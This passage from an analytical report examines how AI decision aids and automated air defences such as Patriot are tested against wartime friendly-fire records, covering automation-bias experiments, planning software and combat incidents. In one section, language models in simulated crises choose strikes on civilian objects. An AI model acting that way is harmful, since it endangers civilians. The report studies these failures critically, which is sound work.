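| 85% | 92% | Identifies it as an enemy |

The third observer makes the mistake despite having the same eyesight and evidence as the others. This is an illustration, and INCIDER uses different formulas, but real incidents fit the pattern. In 1991, two American A-10 aircraft destroyed two British armoured vehicles and killed nine soldiers. Dean and Handley list three possible contributing factors: the pilots were in the wrong place, had little training in recognising British vehicles, and expected to see the enemy.

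Other researchers also treat expectation as a cause of friendly fire. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (Greitzer and Andrews, 2008) argues for training soldiers to counter it. In Canada, *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) describes a similar model, in which evidence builds up until it crosses a threshold. Laboratory experiments with people "generally supported" the model, and other experiments in the same project found that uncertain visual and behavioural cues can make identification less accurate. These results support the mechanism, but computer-based experiments don't measure the error rate in war.

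### How far anyone has validated INCIDER

INCIDER's formulas began as theories that its developers drew from published research and their own analysis. When Dstl used a prototype to help choose between possible purchases, the parameters came from military judgment. Dean and Handley describe the result as a "subjective measure" of how much each option would help. They also report that the model produced misidentifications of the kind that lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that serving personnel called it the best representation of the process they had seen. This praise shows that the model looks right to experts, but they could be wrong about how much fatigue matters compared with, say, a bad briefing.

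Dean and Handley acknowledged that the relationships in the model "have not been validated or calibrated". Dstl planned to ask experts whether the simulated behaviour was plausible and to check whether the model could replay historical incidents. It would then put volunteers with known personality profiles through stressful virtual scenarios, starting in July 2006, and later use live exercises. In a later paper from the same team, *Representing a Combat ID Analysis Tool within an Agent Based Constructive Simulation*, Dean, Vincent and colleagues describe putting the approach into a larger simulation. It was still limited to one decision-maker in a static environment. There appears to be no published comparison of INCIDER's error rates with rates from a war.

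The plan to replay historical incidents could easily become circular. Syms, who co-wrote *Modelling and Simulation of Combat ID* (2006) with Dean and others, credits Dstl's catalogue with the understanding of causes and timelines that made INCIDER possible. If developers read in the catalogue that bad briefings often come before misidentifications, build that link into the model, and then find the same link when they run the model on cases from the catalogue, they have learned only that the program works as they intended. Dean and Handley don't specify which incidents they would use, so Dstl may have avoided this problem. One safeguard would be to build the model from, say, incidents before 2003 and test it on those from Iraq.

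Even a clean split wouldn't give an error rate, because the catalogue omits the far more common occasions when a soldier recognised a friendly vehicle and didn't fire. A model could reproduce every incident in the catalogue correctly while its simulated soldiers misidentified friends ten times as often as real soldiers do.

Modelling how one person identifies a target also does not give a battalion's friendly-fire rate. To estimate that rate, Dean and Handley considered calibrating the model against historical events, which could then not be used to test it. They also considered giving every unit in a constructive simulation its own version of INCIDER, but expected this to be costly and to need immense computing power. Neither method would necessarily capture what they call risk compensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks, as drivers may do in cars with better brakes. Soldiers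 with a good decision aid might fire sooner or at longer range, and so lose some of the protection it gives.

Dstl expected INCIDER, with parameters set by experts, to support only coarse comparisons of how much different factors matter. It planned to refine those comparisons with experiments in virtual environments, and to estimate absolute effects only after checking both the model and the virtual environments against live exercises. But live exercises are an uncertain guide to war, as the American training data show, so a model that matched them perfectly could still get the wartime rate of friendly fire wrong by a large factor.

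## What have experiments with AI decision aids measured?

Most experiments on decision aids have measured whether people take a machine's advice, or how quickly software can produce a plan. Experiments with human participants give real error rates, which programmers of a constructive simulation would otherwise have to guess. But the rates depend heavily on the set-up. In one experiment, people gave up about half of their correct answers when a robot disagreed with them, while in another they almost entirely ignored the aid. None of the experiments appears to have compared its error rates with combat records.

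### Two aids that show who is a friend

Two Canadian experiments give good evidence that a working aid can prevent attacks on friendly soldiers, at least in a simulation. They predate modern AI and tested simpler devices for foot soldiers. An identification-friend-or-foe device sits on the rifle. When the soldier aims at someone and presses a key, the device sends a signal, and a light turns blue if the target carries a matching transponder. A blue-force tracker is a handheld map that shows friendly soldiers as blue dots.

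In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) asked 24 staff and student volunteers to guard a checkpoint in a modified video game. Computer-controlled soldiers walked into view one at a time. Friends and enemies differed in their weapons, their uniforms, how they walked and whether they were aiming a rifle. Each volunteer did the task with no aid, with the identify-friend-foe rifle device and with the blue-force tracker. Volunteers shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends with either aid than with none. The two aids worked about equally well.

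Volunteers in earlier pilot studies had worried so much about shooting friends that they were too cautious. Bryant and Smith therefore told the new volunteers that the enemy planned to attack an orphanage. An instruction like this can change how often people shoot friends without changing how well they recognise them, so the researchers also used a measure from signal detection theory called d′:

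d′ = z(share of enemies shot) − z(share of friends shot)

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means someone can't tell friends from enemies at all. In the invented case, squads with the aid fired on 81.7% of enemies (490 of 600) and 2.5% of friends, so their d′ is 0.90 − (−1.96), or 2.86. Squads without it fired on 80% of enemies and 5% of friends, which gives 2.49. If the aid had only made squads more reluctant to shoot, both percentages would have fallen and d′ would have stayed about the same. In the Canadian experiment d′ rose with both aids, so the volunteers got better at telling friends from enemies.

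A second experiment, with 24 volunteers, tested the effect of a ten-second delay in the tracker's map. The volunteers still shot more than 90% of the enemies, but they shot many more friendly soldiers than they did with a live map, probably because those soldiers had moved away from their dots and so looked like people who weren't on the map. Warning the volunteers about the delay made no difference.

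Everyone in the second experiment had a tracker throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a delayed map is better or worse than no map. The ten-second delay was also short compared with the lag of real trackers, which Bryant and Smith report was typically several minutes, although those trackers were on vehicles. A simulation that gives the aid perfect data will probably exaggerate its benefit.

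The game was also an easier test of the aids than a war would be, because every figure was either a friend or an enemy. If the light on the rifle stayed off, the target was an enemy. In a real town, the light could also stay off for a civilian or for a friend with a broken transponder.

### How often people follow bad advice

An AI aid usually gives a soldier a judgment rather than a position report, and the soldier has to decide whether to believe it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond when that judgment is worthless. In their first experiment, 135 participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as containing enemies and four as containing civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say from memory whether it contained enemies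 or allies. A humanoid robot, either in the room or on a screen, agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72% of trials, but accuracy fell to 54% in the trials where the robot disagreed. Those trials made up half of the total, and participants almost never changed an answer that the robot agreed with, so their accuracy over all trials was about 63%.

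If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, these figures also imply that participants gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones when it did. They had some sense of when they were right, but not enough to keep them from abandoning correct answers because of the robot's random advice.

Whether this much trust does harm depends on how good the aid is. Suppose people with the same habits make 1,000 identifications, 721 of them right at first:

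| Adviser's accuracy | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (as in the experiment) | 191 | 100 | 630 |
| 66% | 130 | 132 | 723 |
| 95% | 19 | 190 | 892 |

An adviser that is right about two-thirds of the time would leave these people no better or worse off, and a more accurate one would help them. The calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the person's, but dust or darkness could mislead both. The adviser would then correct fewer errors than the table suggests.

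Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't intend to model real military targeting. Their task was a memory test, and participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless. Participants who changed their answers had also been less confident in them (49 out of 100) than those who kept theirs (66). Soldiers who can look again, or who find out what they hit, might be harder to mislead.

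### West Point cadets and the public

Future officers seem less likely than other young people to follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom had attended university and were no older than 25. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was their own side's or an enemy's. An adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

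The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could check every feature themselves. When the AI was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets' answers (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% of the public's changed to match it, an effect called automation bias.

The percentages aren't directly comparable with those for the robot, because they include cases where the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer and participants had no reason to switch. During practice, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate, cadets abandoned roughly 11% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public roughly 35%. With the robot, the figure was 53%.

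Differences in practice scores may also explain the gap. With two possible answers, 52% is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, but the groups also differed in other ways. The public took the test in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025 for a small amount of course credit. The result is consistent with military training reducing automation bias, but it can't show that training was the cause.

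Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, whether a person or an AI, as extensively tested. The description made little difference to the public. If soldiers behave like the cadets, what an army tells them about an aid's test results will affect how they use it, so testers need to give participants the same information that soldiers will get.

Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, which is the refusal of good advice and the opposite of automation bias. They report it in 44% of trials for cadets and 45% for the public, but these figures are probably far too high, because they counted a refusal whenever the advice was right and the participant didn't switch answers. A cadet who started with the right answer, received matching advice from the AI and kept that answer would seem to count as refusing advice.

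The paper describes limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials suggests that the analysis included nearly all the AI advice. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each would produce about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis has 516. Cadets may well refuse good advice more often than they accept bad advice, but these data don't show how often.

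### An Australian study in which labels made no difference

An Australian Army study found that AI labels had no significant effect on decisions to shoot. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed officer cadets clips filmed from the viewpoint of a gunner operating a weapon by remote control, 500 metres from the colleagues he was protecting. In each clip, a person approached one of those colleagues and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. The cadets had about 20 seconds to shoot or hold fire.

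Some clips had a correct text label on the screen, some an incorrect one and some none. The researchers added the labels themselves to imitate a commercial product called Athena AI, so the experiment doesn't measure how accurate that product is. In the first round, 54 cadets watched clear footage. The labels had no effect. The researchers suspected the scenes were too easy, so they showed darker, blurrier footage to another 27 cadets.

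| Label | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper presents these figures as results for only half of the clips, but they match its totals for all of them.)

In the clips where the person held a phone or a gun, the cadets made the correct decision about 94% of the time in clear footage, so even a perfect aid could have raised their score by only about six percentage points. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. If people are wrong 6% of the time, an aid that prevents a tenth of their errors improves their score by 0.6 points and one that prevents half improves it by 3 points, a difference too small for a small experiment to detect. If people are wrong 40% of the time, the gains are 4 and 20 points. A null result on easy scenes is therefore very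 weak evidence of how an aid would perform at dusk, in smoke or in a crowd, where soldiers are most likely to need one.

The labels also made no significant difference in the other clips, in which the person held a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. A ceiling effect doesn't explain this result, because the cadets did badly on these clips. When a person in military clothing held the camera and had an incorrect label, the researchers estimated from their statistical model that cadets had a 32% chance of correctly holding fire in clear footage and a 20% chance in blurred footage.

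Data from Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the cadets shot too readily, although the researchers conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot. They report that in clear footage cadets were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have shot. About half of the clips showed an armed person, so those rates would give an overall score of about 83%, not the reported 77.6%. The reported score does fit if 96% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire and 69% of their decisions to shoot were right. In that case, the cadets fired on just over 40% of the people who held a camera or a phone.

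The labels may have failed to help for several reasons. Half of the labels the cadets saw were wrong, so ignoring them was sensible, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. The cadets also had plenty of time to look for themselves, and they were usually confident in their decisions, even the wrong ones.

The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. It had about 216 decisions for each type of label in clear footage and 108 in blurred footage. Even if every decision were independent, the margin of error on the difference between correct labels and no labels would be about 8 percentage points in clear footage and 12 in blurred footage. An experiment of this size could not reliably detect the benefit of an aid that cut attacks on friends from 4% to 2%.

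### Why tests with unreliable aids may mislead

The cadets in Australia ignored labels that were wrong half the time, while Holbrook's participants often followed a robot that was no more accurate. The main difference was probably that only the cadets could see the aid's mistakes. Both situations occur in war. A gunner may see that a label is wrong, but an officer who approves a strike on a distant building may never find out who was inside.

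All three experiments used advice that was wrong about half the time, but an army would presumably buy a much more accurate aid. The measured rates of automation bias could therefore be too low, because people come to rely on an aid that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

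One practical reason researchers use bad advice is that a good aid rarely makes mistakes. If an aid is right 95% of the time, a participant who watches 12 clips will see an average of 0.6 mistakes, so a hundred participants would produce only about 60 chances to observe automation bias. Testing a good aid realistically requires either many more people or much longer sessions, in which participants have time to get used to the aid being right.

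### How fast, and how valid, is planning software?

The largest claims for AI decision aids come from planning experiments, which measure something quite different. The US Air Force runs the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week event, companies build software for one part of a battle manager's job and compare its output with that of military staff. DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, covered choosing a weapon for an already identified target.

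The software produced ten options in about 8 seconds, while the staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Not all of the software's options would have worked. To illustrate the kind of mistake it made, Claude described a weapon with an infrared sensor being proposed for use in cloudy weather. The 8 seconds does not include the time a person needs to check the options.

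The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". In one case, 70% of its recommendations were valid, and the department says a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of those were valid, each tool would have produced about 1,800 invalid ones that the staff would have had to find.

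DASH-3, in September 2025, moved on to complete courses of action, such as a route for a bomber along with the refuelling and jamming it would need. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, gives these results:

| | Best software | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to produce courses of action | Under a minute | About 19 minutes |
| "Viable and tactically valid" | 97% | 48% |

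There appears to be no public account of what criteria the Air Force used to score validity, how many plans there were, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which plans were the software's. Henley mentions risk, fuel, timing and routing among the things the software considered, so "valid" may mean roughly that a force could carry out the plan. A plan could meet that standard and still send a bomber to the wrong building, so the 97% can't be converted into an engagement error rate.

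The comparison with staff also favoured the software, since it set the best of several tools against typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. Most participants had trained for air operations but faced problems that also involved ships and electronic signals. They worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data and had to absorb about 20 pages of new material. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and text in advance so that its software could use them.

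Some of this is realistic, since wars present unfamiliar problems at short notice, but wartime data won't arrive in clean spreadsheets. The experiment also included little weather, and the organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

A follow-up in May 2026 combined three kinds of tool. One identified and categorised objects, another matched them with weapons, and the third generated courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), an air battle manager said that his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time. Ohlund said that analysis was still under way, and the article gives no figure for validity. Henley's later official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space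 Force integration*, seems to describe the same event and gives no validity figure either.

Error rates matter more when tools are joined, because an early mistake can pass through every later step. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. If the software wrongly labels an object hostile, later tools could still choose a suitable weapon and produce a workable plan to attack it.

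### Language models in war games

Several studies have tested large language models in military roles, but few measure how a person performs with the model's help. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1), which played countries in 90 simulated crises and chose targets themselves. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose an average of 0.90.

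The differences suggest the choice of model matters, but the experiment had no human players for comparison and nobody to reject a bad target. Drinkall used general-purpose models, all now well behind the newest, and says the results don't predict how models adapted for military use would behave.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had 21 possible actions and no correct answers. The models chose between 9 and 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did. Changing the simulated players' backgrounds had no significant effect, even when the researchers described all of them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

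This is a reason for caution about testing decision aids with language models playing the soldiers. If models like these can't represent the difference between a pacifist and a sociopath, they are unlikely to represent the difference between a rested and an exhausted gunner. Newer models may do better, but testers would first have to check them against real people.

Two Brazilian studies tested models that run without an internet connection, which would suit a military base. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), a model answered 8 of 10 questions on air force doctrine correctly in about seven minutes. Three of the four human analysts got all ten right and the other got eight, but they took between 15 and 42 minutes. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), fighter pilots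 rated a model's answers to five questions drawn from a textbook on air tactics. Both studies measure how well a model answers questions about doctrine. That ability is useful in a reference tool, but it is weak evidence of whether a pilot would shoot at the right aircraft.

### What the experiments left out

None of these experiments put anyone in danger or appears to have tested people who had gone without sleep. They also differ from war in the mix of targets, the behaviour of the enemy and what happens after a mistake:

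| Experiment | What it measured | Mix of targets | Opponent | Pressure | Consequences of a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bryant and Smith | Enemies and friends shot | About half enemies | Scripted figures | Told to stop every enemy quickly | None |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Identifications and missile launches | About half enemies | None | Images shown for 0.65 seconds | A reminder that children could die |
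| Kahn and colleagues | Answers changed after advice | Friendly and enemy aircraft, no neutrals | None | 7 or 10 seconds to answer | None |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Decisions to shoot or hold fire | About half armed | Actors on film | Little, with 20-second clips | None |
| DASH-3 | Speed and validity of plans | Not reported | Not described | One hour for unfamiliar problems | None |
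| Drinkall | Targets chosen by language models | Military, civilian and dual-use | Other language models | Not applicable | Simulated casualties |

The even mix of friends and enemies gives researchers plenty of both kinds of error to study. But Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 had thousands of friendly aircraft for every enemy one, and people may behave differently when enemies are so rare.

Bryant and Smith cite historical estimates of friendly fire as background, not as a check on their results. A direct comparison would have been difficult because their error rate depends on the number of friends encountered, which war records almost never contain.

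## Why did automated air defences perform differently in war than in tests?

Automated air defences have failed in war partly because conditions differed from what their designers had assumed, and partly because armies left known faults uncorrected. The best-documented case is Patriot, an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at those it classifies as hostile. In two of their eleven engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units destroyed friendly aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, nobody measured Patriot's performance well enough to establish how many Iraqi missiles it destroyed.

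Patriot's classifier used rules written by engineers, not machine learning. It checked features such as an object's flight path and whether the object answered an electronic identification signal. Its error rates therefore don't predict those of a modern AI classifier. Its mistakes were also easier to trace than a neural network's, because investigators could read the rule that a friendly aircraft had matched. But crews can trust either kind of classifier too much, and a broken identification device can make either kind misidentify an aircraft.

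Patriot is a decision aid only in semi-automatic mode, when it needs an operator's authorisation to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system as an Army psychologist. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard worked at the edge of space, where there was much less to confuse with a target.

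### How many Scuds did Patriot destroy in 1991?

Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and US officials at first claimed that Patriot had destroyed every Scud it engaged. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* describes how the claimed success rate fell as people examined the evidence. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements (roughly four out of 47).

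| Who made the claim | Share of engaged Scuds |
| --- | --- |
| Officials during the war | 100% destroyed |
| Officials after the war | 96%, then 80%, then 70% |
| Army's revised study, April 1992 | 70% hit in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel |
| Army's later estimate of warheads destroyed | Up to 52%, including 25% with "high confidence" |
| GAO, September 1992 | Strong evidence for about 9% |

The Army's revised figures of 70% and 40% include Scuds that Patriot hit but didn't necessarily destroy. The 9% includes only those with good evidence that Patriot destroyed them, so the true share destroyed could be higher.

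The strong evidence was either a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing debris and a Scud slowing sharply after the intercept. For another 16% of engagements, the Army had only weak evidence, which was computer data recording an intercept and the lack of any report of damage on the ground.

The computer recorded a "probable kill" if the interceptor had exploded near the point where the Scud should have been. Fragments from a Patriot warhead spread out as they travel, so the chance of hitting the target falls with the square of the distance. The computer would still record a probable kill if the fuse went off at up to six times the required distance, and at six times that distance the chance of a hit would be one thirty-sixth as high.

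The lack of recorded ground damage was weak evidence because few people had looked for damage. In *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony to Congress on behalf of the GAO, Davis (1992) said that the Army's study of impact sites relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when troops had often filled the crater. Another source was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls, in which some crews reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

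The Army also gave Patriot credit for Scuds that would have failed anyway. *Video evidence on the effectiveness of patriot during the 1991 gulf war* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) describes a Scud warhead that hit a building in Tel Aviv before Patriot was operational in Israel and was recovered intact from a jewellery shop. If a battery had fired at that Scud, the Army could have counted the unexploded warhead as a Patriot success.

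Military records could be wrong even about whether a target existed. One military document recorded that Patriots had engaged a missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on January 18. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, reports of missiles launched at Dhahran that day were mistaken.

### Missing recorders and a faulty clock

Recorded data could have settled many of these questions, but Patriot had no built-in recorder. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), portable recorders were available, but US commanders chose not to use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Lewis and Postol report that recorders ran in only three of about 47 engagements.

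Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data exposed a serious fault. Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision when it converted the count for use in calculations. The error grew with the count, by about 0.0034 seconds for each hour the system had been running. Because a Scud travels about two kilometres a second, even a small timing error made the radar look for it in the wrong place:

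| Hours of continuous running | Timing error | Error in where the radar looked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.003 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.03 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.07 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.34 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the radar would lose the Scud altogether. The designers had expected a mobile battery to run for only a few hours in one place, and Army officials assumed that other users weren't running theirs for eight hours or more. On February 25, the day before the corrected software arrived, a battery at Dhahran that had been on for over 100 hours didn't engage an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers.

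A short test would have missed this fault however many Scuds the testers simulated, because each run would have started with a fresh clock.

### The dispute over the videos

With so few recordings, analysts turned to television footage. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied 31 attempted intercepts on video and counted 24 clear misses. In the other seven, the fireball covered the Scud, and he judged that two or possibly three were hits. He saw no sign that any Scud warhead had been destroyed.

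GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reports experts' objections to using news footage to judge Patriot's performance. News cameras recorded 30 frames a second, too few to capture such fast events, and a single camera can't measure depth. Broadcasters may also have spliced different engagements together. Peter Zimmerman, a defence analyst, told the House committee that a Scud moved about 35 metres between frames, so a well-timed explosion would appear late and behind it. The GAO concluded that the footage couldn't show how many Scuds Patriot had hit or missed, but it didn't do its own technical review of the videos.

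Postol's distances depended on assumptions about the Scuds' speed, and the footage covered only about half of the engagements, so the objections rule out a precise score. They don't make the early claims credible, however, because Postol put most of the misses at hundreds of metres, and a delay of one frame can't explain a gap that large.

If the Army had predicted before the war that Patriot would destroy half of the Scuds, the combat record couldn't have confirmed or refuted the prediction, because supporters could have cited the Army's figure of 52% and critics the GAO's figure of 9%.

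All of these percentages also exclude shots at things that weren't Scuds. The House committee found that at least 45% of the 158 interceptors were fired at debris or false targets. Iraq's modified Scuds broke up as they fell, which gave the computer several objects to choose from. From January 26, batteries in Israel used semi-automatic instead of automatic mode so that they could engage only the fastest-falling piece, the warhead. The wasted shots were an early sign of a tendency to misidentify other objects as missiles, which led to deaths in 2003.

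### How Patriot shot down a Tornado

Patriot did much better against missiles in 2003. Its crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight successes and one probable success, and this time it had observations from other sensors for the eight successes. Patriot's failures in 2003 involved friendly aircraft.

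On March 22, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several faults combined.

The battery's computer had rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The rules were very broad because engineers had based them on the many types of such missiles around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the rules.

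An identification signal should have prevented the mistake. The Patriot sent an encrypted query, but the Tornado's transponder didn't answer, probably because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The aircraft could also answer an unencrypted query, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and had incomplete information about nearby aircraft.

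The crew then saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Ministry of Defence reported that they had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

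A simulation would have reproduced this accident only if its designers had included a silent transponder, missing codes and a battery with poor communications, all at once.

### How Patriot shot down an F/A-18

Soon after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover.

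Commanders had also added a safeguard after the Tornado was lost. They kept the launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode couldn't fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. On April 2, that safeguard failed:

1. Patriot operators near Karbala, in central Iraq, saw a ballistic missile on their screens. There was no such missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference.
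2. Two batteries and a command centre all reported the missile, and the matching reports made everyone more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).
3. An officer at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley believes he only wanted to prepare.
4. One of the batteries was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready.
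5. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

The operators treated three matching reports as independent confirmation. If each post had a 1% chance of seeing a false missile and the errors were independent, all three would see one once in a million times. But *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that Patriot radars could create false missile tracks when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. If one cause misled all three posts, their agreement added almost no evidence that the missile was real.

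Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, nearly shot down the other F/A-18 in White's flight. Citing Army sources, Riggs (2004) reports in *Blue On Blue* that the jet's symbol also changed from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. This crew had orders to launch but had more time, and they checked the flight data and held fire. Riggs, a television reporter embedded with the battalion, also found that none of its data recorders were working, so investigators lacked the data they needed, as they had after the Gulf War twelve years earlier.

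Public accounts differ on whether a person decided to fire. The Washington Post's summary of the official findings describes an order to launch two missiles, while Hawley describes an automatic launch that nobody intended. Anyone using this case to test a simulation of human decisions would have to choose between them.

### What the 18% measures

US Patriot units made eleven engagements in 2003, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Army asked Hawley's team to investigate because 18% of engagements were against friendly aircraft. Ding gives 25%, or three out of twelve, by including the F-16 incident, but in that case the F-16 fired on the battery.

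The 18% is the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft, not the chance that Patriot would fire on a friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. Both rates are uncertain because they rest on two events. The 95% interval for the 18% (two of eleven engagements) runs from about 2% to 52%.

Like friendly fire's share of casualties, the 18% depends on the number of enemies. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2% of engagements. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In such an attack, hesitating could be deadlier than an occasional mistake. But in 2003 crews faced more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, so even a very low rate of mistaking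 friendly aircraft for enemies was dangerous.

The number of sorties understates how often Patriot could have made a mistake, because one flight can pass many batteries. About 60 batteries were in the field, and the Defense Science Board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were one million observations, Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 500,000. By the rule of three, testers would have needed 1.5 million observations without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than that.

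Counting only the two shootdowns also understates how often the classifier was wrong. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, nearly all of which ended without a launch. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, and they did not fire again during the invasion. The lack of further shootdowns therefore doesn't show that the classifier had improved.

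The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and enemy aircraft attacking at the same time. Kuwaiti air defences faced that combination in March 2026 when they shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

### What the Army knew before the war

Testing had already revealed much of what went wrong. Many training exercises had shown that the encrypted identification system performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, the system failed partly because so many radars queried the aircraft that their transponders became overloaded.

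Operational tests had also shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. Hawley found that developers hadn't fully corrected the problem and that the Army hadn't taught crews about it. Testers never checked the developers' assumption that operators would catch the computer's mistakes.

Patriot crews saw false missile tracks just before the war. A unit in Jordan saw them first, but according to an Army report quoted by Riggs, nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Crews in Kuwait then saw false tracks too. A trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, tried to reproduce them for practice but couldn't, so the crews were unable to rehearse for the fault that later contributed to White's death.

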